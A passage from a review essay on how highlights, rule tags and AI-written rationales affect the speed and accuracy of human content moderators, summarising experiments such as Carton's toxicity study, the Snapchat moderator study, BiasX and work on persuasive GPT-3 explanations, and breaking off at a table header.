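Showing a prediction without highlights slowed people down by 1.7 seconds, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding highlights removed the delay. But reviewing with highlights alone was not significantly faster than reviewing with no help, so highlights saved time only when shown with a prediction.

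No version significantly changed accuracy. People who saw the prediction agreed with it about 53% of the time, up from 43% without it, and adding highlights did not change how often they agreed. Seeing the prediction made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Keyword highlights did about as well as those from the neural networks, and Carton and colleagues conclude that a simple dictionary may be good enough. The comparison was weak, though, because the model considered about half the comments harmless, and those had little or nothing highlighted in any version.

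Highlights alone changed the kind of mistake people made. Answers that were too low rose from 27.6% to 35.3%, and answers that were too high fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues call these the false negative and false positive rates, but in every version they add up to 100% with the share of correct answers, so they must be shares of all answers. The formula for d′ needs separate rates for toxic and harmless comments. Putting the published figures into it anyway gives 1.51 without highlights and 1.49 with them, but these values are meaningless, so their similarity is not evidence that people's sensitivity stayed the same.

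The figures support a weaker conclusion. The total number of errors did not change significantly, but answers that were too low made up 61% of errors without highlights and 73% with them, as would happen under a stricter criterion.

### Neglect of unmarked text

Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. Computer-generated marks on mammograms may have a similar effect. According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mark probably draws the search to one area at the expense of others. A wrong mark can also affect how people judge what they find. In one of the paper's experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign lump when the computer's mark was wrong.

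People may also assume that text without a highlight is fine. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages in AI-written text, warns that users may "reasonably infer that the unhighlighted remainder has been checked". Such methods often look for claims that change when a model answers the same question several times. A false claim that the model repeats every time gets no highlight, so people may trust the errors the model is most confident about.

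One result from the toxicity experiment fits this explanation. When the prediction was on the screen, highlights made people agree less often with predictions that a comment was toxic and more often with predictions that it was harmless. Most comments predicted to be harmless had no highlights. People seem to have been more willing to question a prediction when they could see the evidence for it.

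A queue of flagged posts contains few such blanks, so highlights may cause fewer missed violations there than they did in the experiment. They could even help by showing what a flag is based on. A moderator who sees "rats" highlighted in a post about pest control can dismiss the flag in a second. But the same moderator might dismiss the Harker post just as fast, because the highlighted words are Old Harker's, and the author's endorsement comes afterwards and is not highlighted.

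Carton and colleagues did not track people's eye movements, so they couldn't tell whether people skipped the unmarked text or read it and gave it too little weight. A designer would want to know, because a reminder to read everything would only help people who had skipped it.

### When the highlights are bad

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) varied the quality of the highlights in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*. Their crowdworkers answered one of three questions about each document: whether a scientific abstract described a study of people over 60, whether it described a study of technology for socialising online, or whether an Amazon review was about a book.

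Ramírez and colleagues used passages that earlier crowdworkers had highlighted to justify their own answers. Two researchers had judged whether each passage would help someone answer correctly, so the team could build screens on which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of documents had useful highlights. Another version merged several people's highlights and used a stronger colour for words that more people had chosen. A control group saw plain text. The table gives medians from this experiment, which collected 14,085 judgments from 1,337 people.

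| Question | Time, plain text | Fastest time with highlights | Accuracy, plain text | Accuracy, all highlights useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People over 60? | 12.75 s | 12.41 s (merged) | 67% | 78% |
| Online social technology? | 32.52 s | 18.51 s (0% useful) | 67% | 67% |
| A book? | 15.62 s | 9.45 s (100% useful) | 94% | 94% |

The rise from 67% to 78% was not statistically significant, so even perfect highlights didn't reliably improve accuracy. They did save time on the questions about technology and books, but made little difference on the question about age, perhaps because readers could easily scan for phrases like "aged 60 and older" themselves.

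People whose highlights were all useless answered the technology question fastest. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these people learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere. That might explain why they were faster than people with a mixture of good and bad highlights, but not why they finished 14 seconds sooner than people with no highlights. They may have hurried. They were also significantly less accurate than people with useful highlights, so a platform that measured only decision time would have chosen the useless ones.

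Misleading highlights hurt performance far more than irrelevant ones. For the technology question, Ramírez and colleagues calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. It was 0.72 for plain text, about 0.7 for documents with irrelevant highlights, and between 0.18 and 0.55 for documents whose highlights pointed towards the wrong answer. Some of that gap may come from the documents themselves, since confusing abstracts are more likely to get misleading highlights.

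Highlights saved the most time on long documents. In a second experiment, people answered the technology question about the longest abstracts, and 83% of the highlights were useful. Highlights cut the median time from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds with six abstracts to a page, and from 31.45 to 20.65 seconds with three to a page and twice as many pages. Median accuracy was 67% in every group.

These abstracts were at least 2,150 characters long, or roughly 340 words, which takes nearly a minute and a half to read at a normal pace. Even the people without highlights must have been skimming. The highlights replaced readers' own guesses about what to skim with somebody else's, which were good enough to save time with no visible loss of accuracy.

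Highlights may save less time than measured, because many people gave up on the longer pages before completing the first one. Only 23% of those who got plain text took on the task, compared with 41% of those who got highlights. The plain-text group was therefore probably more committed, and committed people may take more time. But a short experiment could also understate the benefit, because moderators use the same screen for months. In the first experiment, only people with highlights made fewer mistakes as they gained experience.

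The same team also tried highlights from three automated tools of the time, two that summarised documents and one that answered questions. Only 18% to 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the tool and the question, and none of the tools improved accuracy. The question-answering tool searched for supporting evidence even in papers unrelated to the question, so it sometimes marked misleading passages. Software that highlights something in every flagged post will have this problem whenever a flag is wrong, because a harmless post contains no violation to mark.

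### Highlights from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the toxicity experiment with highlights from a large language model. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent. In that study, 63 students each checked ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. For some of the students, the model had highlighted key facts in the question and the parts of its answer that relied on them.

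Highlights cut the average time from 62.38 to 47.26 seconds. They raised the students' accuracy from 78.8% to 84.5% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 72.2% to 54.8% when the AI was wrong, so students with highlights accepted nearly half of the AI's wrong answers.

Nguyen and colleagues report results for right and wrong answers separately, so we can estimate d′. If accepting an answer counts as a yes, the criterion moved from about −0.1 to −0.45 with highlights, and d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. These figures are rough because they use group averages and the students varied a lot. They suggest that highlights made people more willing to accept an answer and, if anything, slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

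With these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%. In the first section's invented queue, where 65% of flags are correct, accuracy would fall from 76.5% to 74%. If highlights saved the same amount of time there, they would break even if avoiding one error was worth about ten minutes of review time. Checking arithmetic is very different from judging slurs, so a platform shouldn't rely on these exact numbers.

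Professionals may respond differently from students and crowdworkers. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations, with or without highlights on likely errors. Some highlights came from software and others from the combined edits of other professionals. Neither kind made translators consistently faster. With highlights, most were slower on medical texts and faster on social media posts than they later were without them. Sarti and colleagues suspect that highlighted medical terms prompt translators to check terminology, while stylistic problems are quick to fix.

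The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and missing negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. Yet most said the highlights hadn't influenced their work or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called them a distraction.

Users can also overrate highlights. In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), eight of ten moderators who tried a tool for navigating online discussions praised its highlights, mainly for efficiency, but the study didn't time them.

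### When the marked words are enough

Highlights are enough when a reviewer can decide the case as soon as they see the marked words. Examples include a home address in a long document and the name of a banned organisation under a rule with no exceptions. The planted translation errors were similar, because a translator who looked at a reversed number could see at once that it was wrong.

In the toxicity experiment, by contrast, people needed only ten seconds to read and judge a comment without help, so highlights could save little search time. Carton and colleagues suspect that the hard part was predicting how other people would react to the offensive words, and a highlight doesn't help with that. It also doesn't show that a writer is being sarcastic, quoting a slur to condemn it, or replying to something further up the thread.

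Designers also have to decide how much to mark, and the recommendations from the two older studies conflict. Carton and colleagues recommend catching as much relevant content as possible, because people neglect what is unmarked. Ramírez and colleagues recommend marking only what the software is confident about, or merging several sources, because bad highlights mislead. The length of the content seems a sensible way to choose. Reviewers will skim a long document however it is marked, so a misleading highlight there can do a lot of harm. A short post can have many highlights or none, since the moderator should be reading all of it anyway.

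For the Harker post, generous highlights would cover both "Norlanders are rats" and "Somebody had to say it." The moderator would be less likely to overlook the second phrase, but would still have to work out that it endorses the comparison in the first, so the post can't be excused as merely quoting it.

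## Naming the rule that was broken

Naming the rule at issue could save moderators some of the work that remains when a post only has highlights. Generic policy text is easier to provide than rule tags, because a platform writes it only once, while a person or a program has to add tags to each post. When professional moderators tried both, tags made them a little faster and generic text made no difference.

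### Rule text and tags on the same post

A moderator who sees generic text still has to find the comparison in the Harker post, work out whom it is about, and decide whether the exception for quotation applies. Tags show the comparison and its target, so the moderator only has to decide about the exception.

Tags can help with the exception too, if the scheme has a label for it. PLEAD, a collection of 3,535 hand-tagged posts, includes a tag called "negative stance" for words that reject a hateful statement. If the Harker post ended with "I walked out", those words would get the tag, but "Somebody had to say it" would not. Under this scheme, a post is hateful if it has all the tags that a rule requires and no negative stance, so anyone who knows the scheme can work out the verdict from the tags.

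Generic text should be most useful to people who don't know the rules well. Some rulebooks are so long that a new moderator can hardly remember everything in them, though an experienced one may know the relevant paragraph by heart. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) count about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of Bluesky, a small social network, and about 26,000 in Meta's.

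### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of help with no help. They recruited 25 experienced professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts from PLEAD: 800 with no help, 800 with the text of the rule, and 800 with tags. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and used each block of 800 posts equally often in each, so an easy block couldn't favour one condition.

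Calabrese and colleagues used tags made by people because the best published model at the time scored only 53% on a measure of tag quality, and they thought that so many mistakes would hide the effect of correct tags. They then added errors deliberately. On each screen, 80% of the posts were violations with correct explanations, and 10% were violations with wrong ones, such as a target tag on the wrong group. The other 10% were harmless posts presented as violations, some of which were missing their negative-stance tag. The researchers edited the errors by hand to make them plausible, since silly mistakes might have led moderators to ignore the explanations altogether.

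| | Rule text | Tags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| 95% range for that change | −0.61 to +0.65 s | −1.97 to −0.71 s |
| Moderators who got faster | 20% | 36% |
| No significant change | 52% | 52% |
| Moderators who got slower | 28% | 12% |
| Said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Said they used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Said they ignored it | 12% | 8% |

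Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4%. With that saving, a moderator who judges 198 posts an hour could judge 214. The tags had a statistically significant effect (p < .001), but the rule text did not (p = .94). Both estimates account for the length of the post and each moderator's usual speed. Without help, moderators' average times ranged from 6.58 to 45.03 seconds per post.

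The moderators can't have read the rule text very often. The 47-word sample text that Calabrese and colleagues published takes about 12 seconds to read. If the real texts were similar, an average increase of at most 0.65 seconds per post means that moderators read them in full on no more than about one post in twenty, unless the reading saved them time elsewhere. Their survey answers are consistent with this.

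The order of the screens makes the individual results less reliable. All three moderators who slowed down with tags were among the nine who started on that screen. Two of those nine got faster with tags, compared with seven of the other 16. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from those they usually review, so they probably needed time to get used to them on whichever screen came first. This effect roughly cancels out in the average, because each screen came first for eight or nine people, but not in individual results, so they don't show that tags slow down one moderator in eight.

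The 95% range for the tags is probably too narrow as well. The statistical model gives each moderator a separate usual speed but assumes that tags change everyone's time by the same amount. If tags affect people differently, a sample of 25 leaves more uncertainty about moderators in general than the table shows.

After the experiment, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the tags and 8% preferred the rule text. They complained that some tags were wrong and that they still had to read the whole post for context. Because of that reading, they didn't think a better tag design could make them much faster.

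### How large a loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed

Calabrese and colleagues report that the tags saved time "without any loss in accuracy". More exactly, they found no statistically significant change, either overall or in the posts with deliberate errors. Moderators made about 20,000 decisions on each screen. If they were right about 85% of the time, the difference between two screens is uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points either way.

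A 0.7-point loss of accuracy could matter. With 1.34 seconds saved and 0.007 extra errors per decision, the tags would save about three minutes of staff time for each extra error. A platform that thinks a wrong decision does more harm than losing three minutes of staff time can't tell from this experiment whether the tags are worthwhile.

Slight hurrying could cause such a loss. On the invented curve for moderators without highlights, accuracy rises by half a point per second between 20 and 30 seconds, so deciding 1.34 seconds sooner would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points. Experienced moderators may be on a flatter part of their curve, where hurrying reduces accuracy less. The tags may have made the task easier or made moderators slightly less careful, and the averages are consistent with either explanation.

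Overall accuracy is also a poor test of over-reliance here, because nine posts in ten were violations. A moderator who removed everything would have been right 90% of the time, and the moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92% without help. Even the violations with wrong tags don't reveal over-reliance, because Calabrese and colleagues altered the tags so that together they still described a violation. A moderator who believed them would have reached the right decision for the wrong reason.

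Only the harmless posts could show whether moderators trusted the tags too much. Moderators made about 2,000 decisions per screen on these posts and about 2,000 on violations with wrong tags, so the uncertainty for each group is about 2.2 percentage points. The tags could therefore have caused two extra wrongful removals per hundred harmless posts without the researchers noticing.

All these margins treat every decision as independent, although the same 25 people made them. If the effect of tags on accuracy varied between moderators with a standard deviation of three points, the average effect for 25 moderators would be uncertain by about 1.2 points, however many posts each one judged. To show that tags do no harm, researchers would need a non-inferiority test, in which they decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy they would accept.

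### Intent tags and untrained reviewers

A later experiment found almost the opposite pattern. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people through Clickworker, a crowdworking site, and had each judge about 63 posts from a collection that includes a lot of implicit hate. Some saw tags for intent, such as "threat" or "derogation", and others saw tags on the groups that a post mentions. For comparison, the researchers also put tags on random words. Another screen showed a classifier's estimate of the probability that the post was hateful, and a final one showed a random number instead.

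| Screen | Seconds per post | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 27.04 | 67% |
| Intent tags | 33.33 | 79% |
| Intent tags on random words | 38.28 | 66% |
| Group tags | 34.12 | 68% |
| Group tags on random words | 39.52 | 64% |
| Classifier's probability | 31.78 | 71% |
| Random probability | 33.67 | 67% |

Intent tags added 6.3 seconds per post and prevented 12 errors per hundred posts, or 52 extra seconds for each error prevented. Most platforms would accept that delay. The true delay may be shorter, because participants rated how helpful the explanations were on every screen that had any. If the timer ran while they did so, some of the extra seconds went to the rating.

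Comparing real intent tags with random ones avoids this problem, since people rated both. People were five seconds faster and 13 points more accurate with the real tags than with the random ones, so hurrying can't be the explanation. Random tags made people 11 seconds slower than they were with no help, and no more accurate. In the experiment by Ramírez and colleagues, useless highlights didn't slow people down like this. A label such as "threat" on an innocent word may be harder to ignore than a patch of colour, because the reader tries to make sense of it.

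Intent tags probably worked so well partly because they come close to giving the answer. A "derogation" tag implies that the post is hateful, whereas group tags show only whom a post is about, and they raised accuracy by just one point. The intent tags were also unusually good. Software produced them, but five senior moderators selected and corrected the examples, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four moderators agreed. Participants who saw these tags were in effect getting advice from experts. Those who saw the classifier's probability were right 71% of the time, about as often as the classifier itself (70%).

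### Does practice explain the difference?

The results suggest that tags only save professionals the time it takes to match a rule to the words, because professionals already know the rules. For untrained reviewers, who don't know them, tags seem to improve judgment but add more to think about. Calabrese and colleagues similarly expected explanations to help newly trained crowdworkers more than moderators who know the policy by heart, and they didn't expect professionals to become more accurate.

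The story is plausible, but neither experiment tested it, because neither gave the same posts and tags to both kinds of reviewer. Other differences between the experiments could explain the results just as well. Implicit hate is harder to recognise, which leaves more room for tags to help. The Snapchat moderators also saw wrong explanations on a fifth of their posts, while experts had checked the tags that the crowdworkers saw.

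The participants in *Hate Explained* may have been trained after all. The paper's methods description says they came from Clickworker, but its ethics appendix refers to "professional moderators trained in the handling of hate speech". If the appendix is right about the 100 participants, the contrast between professionals and novices disappears.

If tags improve accuracy by helping people who are unfamiliar with the rules, the weaker moderators in the Snapchat experiment should have gained the most. Some of these professionals had plenty of room to improve, since the least accurate was right only 73% of the time without help. Some of their apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, though, which came from crowdworkers' labels. Calabrese and colleagues don't report whether the weaker moderators gained the most, but they have released the anonymised decisions, so somebody could check.

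### How good machine-made tags are

In practice a platform would have to use software-generated tags without experts to correct them. Models have improved since the Snapchat experiment. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained a newer model on PLEAD, which raised the score for tag quality from 53% to 70%. This score combines precision and recall over the parts of each explanation. The model got the whole explanation exactly right for only 26% of posts, compared with 80% in the Snapchat experiment, although some of its mistakes would be as trivial as an extra word in a span.

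The tags were much worse on unfamiliar combinations of words and groups. A model recognised "should be shot" as a threat in a post about lesbians but missed it in a post about Indigenous Australians. On a test of such combinations, the score fell to 23%. Adding synthetic posts to the training data, so that every insult appeared with every group, raised it to 45%. It also made the model more likely to tag posts in general, so it more often mistook posts that reject a hateful remark for violations. A moderator would need to catch that mistake if the Harker post ended with "I walked out".

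General-purpose models don't do this reliably either. In *SPAR-Hate*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mark the target and the attacking words in each post and say whether the attack was harmful. Given a few examples, it scored 2.6% for getting all three exactly right in English. The score rose to 15.8% when the model proposed tags from three points of view (a victim's, a moderator's and a cultural bystander's) and then chose among them.

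Exact-match scores exaggerate the problem, because models often find the right place but mark too many words. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 scored 19% for marking exactly the right attacking words but 62% when overlapping words also counted. A moderator would hardly mind if the tag covered "are rats and they'll strip the town bare" instead of "are rats". People also disagree about the exact words. *Learning to Explain* (2026) cites an agreement score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect, for human annotators marking evidence of hate, compared with 0.84 for marking the words that make a film review positive or negative. Even with credit for overlap, GPT-5.4 scored only 31% for all three parts together in Chinese, or 34% with the three points of view.

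We can make a rough guess at how many tags could be wrong before they stop saving moderators time. Suppose moderators take five seconds longer with a wrong set of tags than with a correct one, as they did with random tags in *Hate Explained*. The Snapchat moderators saved 1.34 seconds on average with errors in a fifth of the explanations, so correct tags alone would have saved them about 2.3 seconds. The tags would then stop saving time once slightly under half of them were wrong. Plausible mistakes may slow moderators less than random tags, but they could reduce accuracy more.

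Software could also name the rule by quoting the policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to choose which of Bluesky's labels fitted each post and quote the policy passages that supported the choice. When the models chose the same label, they mostly cited the same rules. When they disagreed, their citations differed too, and each model could find support in the policy for its choice. Two of the researchers judged which model had the better support in these cases, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. A quotation can therefore look convincing for either label in a hard case. A platform might benefit more from running two models and warning the moderator when they cite different rules.

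Naming one rule can also distract moderators from another. If the screen names only the rule against insults, a moderator who decides that the post isn't an insult may clear it without noticing that it promotes drug abuse. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule that a post breaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 0.79 overall but only 0.54 when rare violations counted as much as common ones.

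Better tags would still leave some of the hardest decisions to the moderator. The Snapchat moderators said that in their regular work they are most often unsure because of slang, unfamiliar symbols and a lack of cultural context. A tag can mark a word as a slur, but a moderator who has never seen the word needs a sentence explaining what it means.

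## Adding a written reason

A written reason can explain an unfamiliar slur in one sentence. The Greek word "αδελφή" means "sister" or "nun", but people also use it as an insult for gay men. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches posts against lists of such words (3,904 in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek). A language model then identifies the writer's intended meaning and drafts an explanation of the flag.

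Rationales have made untrained reviewers more accurate in some experiments and had no effect in others. Where researchers timed the decisions, rationales didn't make them faster.

### What a sentence can add

Highlights and tags can only mark words that are in the post, and sometimes the offence isn't in any particular word. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone telling a woman to have "one of the boys" carry something because it is too heavy for her. There is nothing obvious to highlight, but a written reason can state the stereotype that women are physically weak.

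A rationale can also explain why an alarming post is harmless. In one post from the same collection, a person swears at length about the rain. A highlight would mark the swear words and make the post look worse, whereas the rationale "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate" indicates to the moderator that the post is harmless.

Sometimes the moderator lacks a fact. Another post describes Alabama as a place "where eharmony and ancestry are the same website". A moderator can see that the joke is about incest only if they know that eharmony is a dating site and Ancestry is for tracing relatives.

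### Four screens and thirty posts

Zhang and colleagues had 454 crowdworkers judge the same 30 short posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The researchers picked the 20 hard posts from a classifier's mistakes, choosing ones that two researchers agreed were difficult but had a clear answer.

Each worker used one of four screens. The first gave no help, and the second named only the group that the post targeted. The third showed a full rationale written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the fourth showed one written by two of the researchers, whom the paper calls experts. Workers chose from four labels: "allow", "lenient" for posts that are aggressive or profane but not prejudiced, "moderate" for prejudiced posts, and "block" for hate speech and encouragement of violence.

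| What people saw | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but alarming | Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Model's rationale | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Experts' rationale | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

Expert rationales raised accuracy by 4.7 points overall, by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on harmless but alarming ones. They did not raise accuracy on easy posts. Workers took a median of 10.6 seconds per post without help and between 14.6 and 15.0 seconds on each of the other three screens.

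The expert rationales in effect revealed the correct answer, since researchers on the same team had decided which posts were toxic, but many workers didn't accept it. If we count only the choice between harmless and toxic, workers were right 80.4% of the time with expert rationales, and 64.1% of the time on subtly toxic posts. They would have scored 100% by accepting every rationale. Some workers probably disagreed with the researchers about what is toxic. Liberal participants matched the researchers' answers more often than conservative ones did.

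Moderators usually decide only whether a post breaks the rule, so a gain measured with four labels is hard to translate to their work. On the harmless but alarming posts, expert rationales beat the model's by 9.8 points with four labels, but by only 2.4 points when "allow" and "lenient" count as the same answer. Most of that advantage came from telling two kinds of harmless post apart. Zhang and colleagues don't give the simpler measure for the screen without help, so the gain on a yes-or-no decision could be well below 4.7 points.

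### Why two words cost four seconds

Reading time can't explain most of the delay. The name of the targeted group is only one or two words long, but showing it added about 4 seconds, nearly as much as a whole rationale. Showing the name didn't improve overall accuracy either, and accuracy on easy posts was almost 4 points lower than with no help.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the name gave people more to think about. A moderator who sees "women" next to a post about carrying something heavy has to work out the connection that a full rationale would state. The workers' reports fit this explanation, since 56% of those who saw only the name found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw a rationale of either kind. The group tags in *Hate Explained* had a similar effect, raising accuracy by one point but adding seven seconds.

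Once the screen shows something extra, turning it into a good sentence may add very little time. Reviewers who saw an expert rationale took at most 0.4 seconds longer than those who saw the name alone, and were 4.8 points more accurate. Because different people used the two screens, a gap of a few tenths of a second isn't precise, but it is clearly small compared with the first four seconds.

### The price of a correct decision

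Expert rationales added 4 to 5 seconds per post and produced 4.7 more correct decisions per hundred posts. Each extra correct decision therefore took roughly 85 to 106 seconds of additional reviewer time, which most platforms would probably accept. The intent tags in *Hate Explained* took less time, at 52 seconds per error prevented.

The calculation combines median times with mean accuracy, because those are the figures Zhang and colleagues report. A platform pays for total time, which depends on the mean. If rationales make a few slow decisions much slower, the mean rises while the median hardly moves, and each extra correct decision takes longer than calculated. The time would also be higher for a yes-or-no decision, where the accuracy gap between expert and model rationales was 3 points. If the gain over no help was about the same, each extra correct decision took between 133 and 167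 seconds.

Rationales could produce more correct decisions for the time they add in a queue without easy posts. If they slowed reviewers equally on every kind of post, each extra correct decision on the 20 hard posts took only 54 to 67 seconds of added time, while the added time on easy posts produced no extra correct decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing rationales only for hard posts.

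None of these figures includes the time experts spend writing. An expert who can write the rationale has already judged the post and could decide the case directly. The expert screen is useful for showing what a very accurate model might achieve. GPT-3.5 didn't come close. Its rationales added four seconds and left overall accuracy unchanged at 61.8%.

### How often the rationale has to be right

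GPT-3.5 correctly classified all the easy posts and nine of the ten harmless but alarming ones, but only six of the ten subtly toxic ones. Its rationale described the Alabama post as a joke about two unrelated websites. Without help, 55.4% of workers judged that post correctly, compared with 39.8% of those shown the model's rationale and 60.0% of those shown the expert rationale.

We can use these results to estimate how often a model's rationales must be correct to improve accuracy, if we assume that a correct rationale from the model helps as much as an expert's and that the posts it got wrong were no harder than the rest. On subtly toxic posts, a correct rationale then raised accuracy by 7.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 4.8, so rationales would help if more than 40% were correct. On the Alabama post, the wrong rationale lowered accuracy by 15.6 points and the right one raised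 it by only 4.6, so by those figures 77% would have to be correct. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-4, the next OpenAI model, was right about 80% of the subtly toxic posts, which is well above the first threshold and slightly above the second.

Only the workers who saw the experts' rationales became more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues' survey of the workers didn't reveal this difference. Among those who saw the model's rationales, 77.1% agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78.1% of those who saw the experts'.

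Newer models write better rationales, but not reliably good ones. *HateXScore* (2026) presents a set of measures for explanations of hate speech and compares several models. Almost all gave a clear decision on explicit hate, but only some of their rationales used the right evidence and matched the policy. The models differed more on implicit hate, where a rationale is most useful to a moderator.

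A wrong rationale can also sound like good policy. Liartis and colleagues told their models to treat quotations as non-hateful, which is a sensible default. Given the same instruction, a model might write of the Harker post, "The author is only reporting what Old Harker said." That matches a real exception in the platform's rule, so a moderator in a hurry might accept it and leave the post up.

### An argument for either verdict

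Language models can produce a plausible rationale for whichever verdict the prompt asks them to defend. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested how far such rationales sway people. They had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not. Across three rounds, 2,400 people rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5, some without seeing an explanation.

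| Tweets | No explanation | "Hateful" explanation | "Not hateful" explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled harmless | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 |
| Labelled hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 |

Wrong explanations shifted people's ratings about as much as right ones. Only explanations of why a hateful tweet was hateful had no effect, presumably because people could already see that it was.

People were also worse at spotting a false accusation than a false defence. They found accusations almost as persuasive when the tweet was harmless (3.37 out of 5) as when it was hateful (3.60). The gap was wider for defences, which scored 3.03 for harmless tweets and 2.33 for hateful ones. This is a bad sign for review queues, because the rationale for a flag is usually an accusation, and a moderator who believes a false one removes a harmless post.

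Readers seem to have recognized bad arguments more easily when they were laid out step by step. When Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to reason step by step, its explanations changed the average rating significantly only when they supported the correct label. The researchers suggest that the model had to invent convoluted steps to defend a wrong label, and that readers noticed.

GPT-3 was poor at supplying missing context. Asked for the background to a tweet, it often just summarised the tweet.

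The paper's best-known result is that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but chance alone could produce a similar figure. Wang and colleagues counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority verdict of three people who saw an explanation differed from that of three other people who saw none. Panels of three often disagree by chance, and they had deliberately chosen half the tweets from those on which earlier annotators split two to one. If each rater had a two-in-three chance of giving the more common answer on those tweets and a 95% chance on the others, two panels would disagree on about 20% of the tweets even if nobody saw an explanation. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that explanations mislead people.

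Wang and colleagues didn't report decision times, but the length of the explanations must affect them. They found that showing the arguments for both verdicts mostly cancelled the shifts in ratings. But with step-by-step reasoning, each pair of arguments averaged 173 words, which takes about 45 seconds to read. Of the 300 raters who got these pairs, 69 didn't scroll to the end.

### When the verdict is already on the screen

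A rationale usually implies a verdict, so some of the gain in *BiasX* may have come from the verdict rather than the reasoning. A researcher can separate the two effects by showing every reviewer the verdict and only some of them the rationale.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested written rationales with 320 people, though not on a moderation task. Each person made 20 predictions from a table of facts, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions. The rest also saw a rationale in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

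Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44). People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral rationale, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, so the extra trust didn't make them more accurate.

The extremely persuasive rationales also made people slower to respond, and the true delay was longer than the measured one. The text appeared word by word, and the timer started only once all of it was on the screen, so the recorded times exclude any reading people did before then. At the average speed Marusich and colleagues used, a 60-word rationale would take almost four seconds to appear.

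Other experiments also found little benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. People who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning did no better than people who saw only its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people who could not check the AI's answers more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct.

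Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, studied which features of a rationale persuade people. They had 68 people check six factual answers each, with the AI's reasoning either visible or hidden until they clicked. Half of the rationales contained a planted error. For example, one rationale had Miami in California but still reached the correct conclusion that it is not on the West Coast.

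People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The last sentence of the rationale made a larger difference. People accepted 96% of answers when it was something like "I am confident in my reasoning" and 84% when it expressed doubt. A platform could remove such sentences from its rationales unless it has checked that they match how often the model is right.

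Sun and colleagues' results can't show whether rationales improve accuracy, because every participant had access to one. Accepting an answer after flawed reasoning also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the answer about Miami was right. Sun and colleagues didn't report decision times. Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

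### Explaining what an earlier judgment missed

One recent experiment did find a large gain over a verdict alone. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to look for evidence that an earlier judgment had overlooked. They rewarded the model for pointing out a pattern only if knowing about it would improve on that judgment.

Guo and colleagues then asked 232 people whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations with a chatbot was toxic. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority vote of a large, varied group of annotators. Every screen included a label from one part of that group, and each person judged seven conversations with each of four kinds of help. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance.

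| Help in addition to the earlier label | Accuracy | 95% range |
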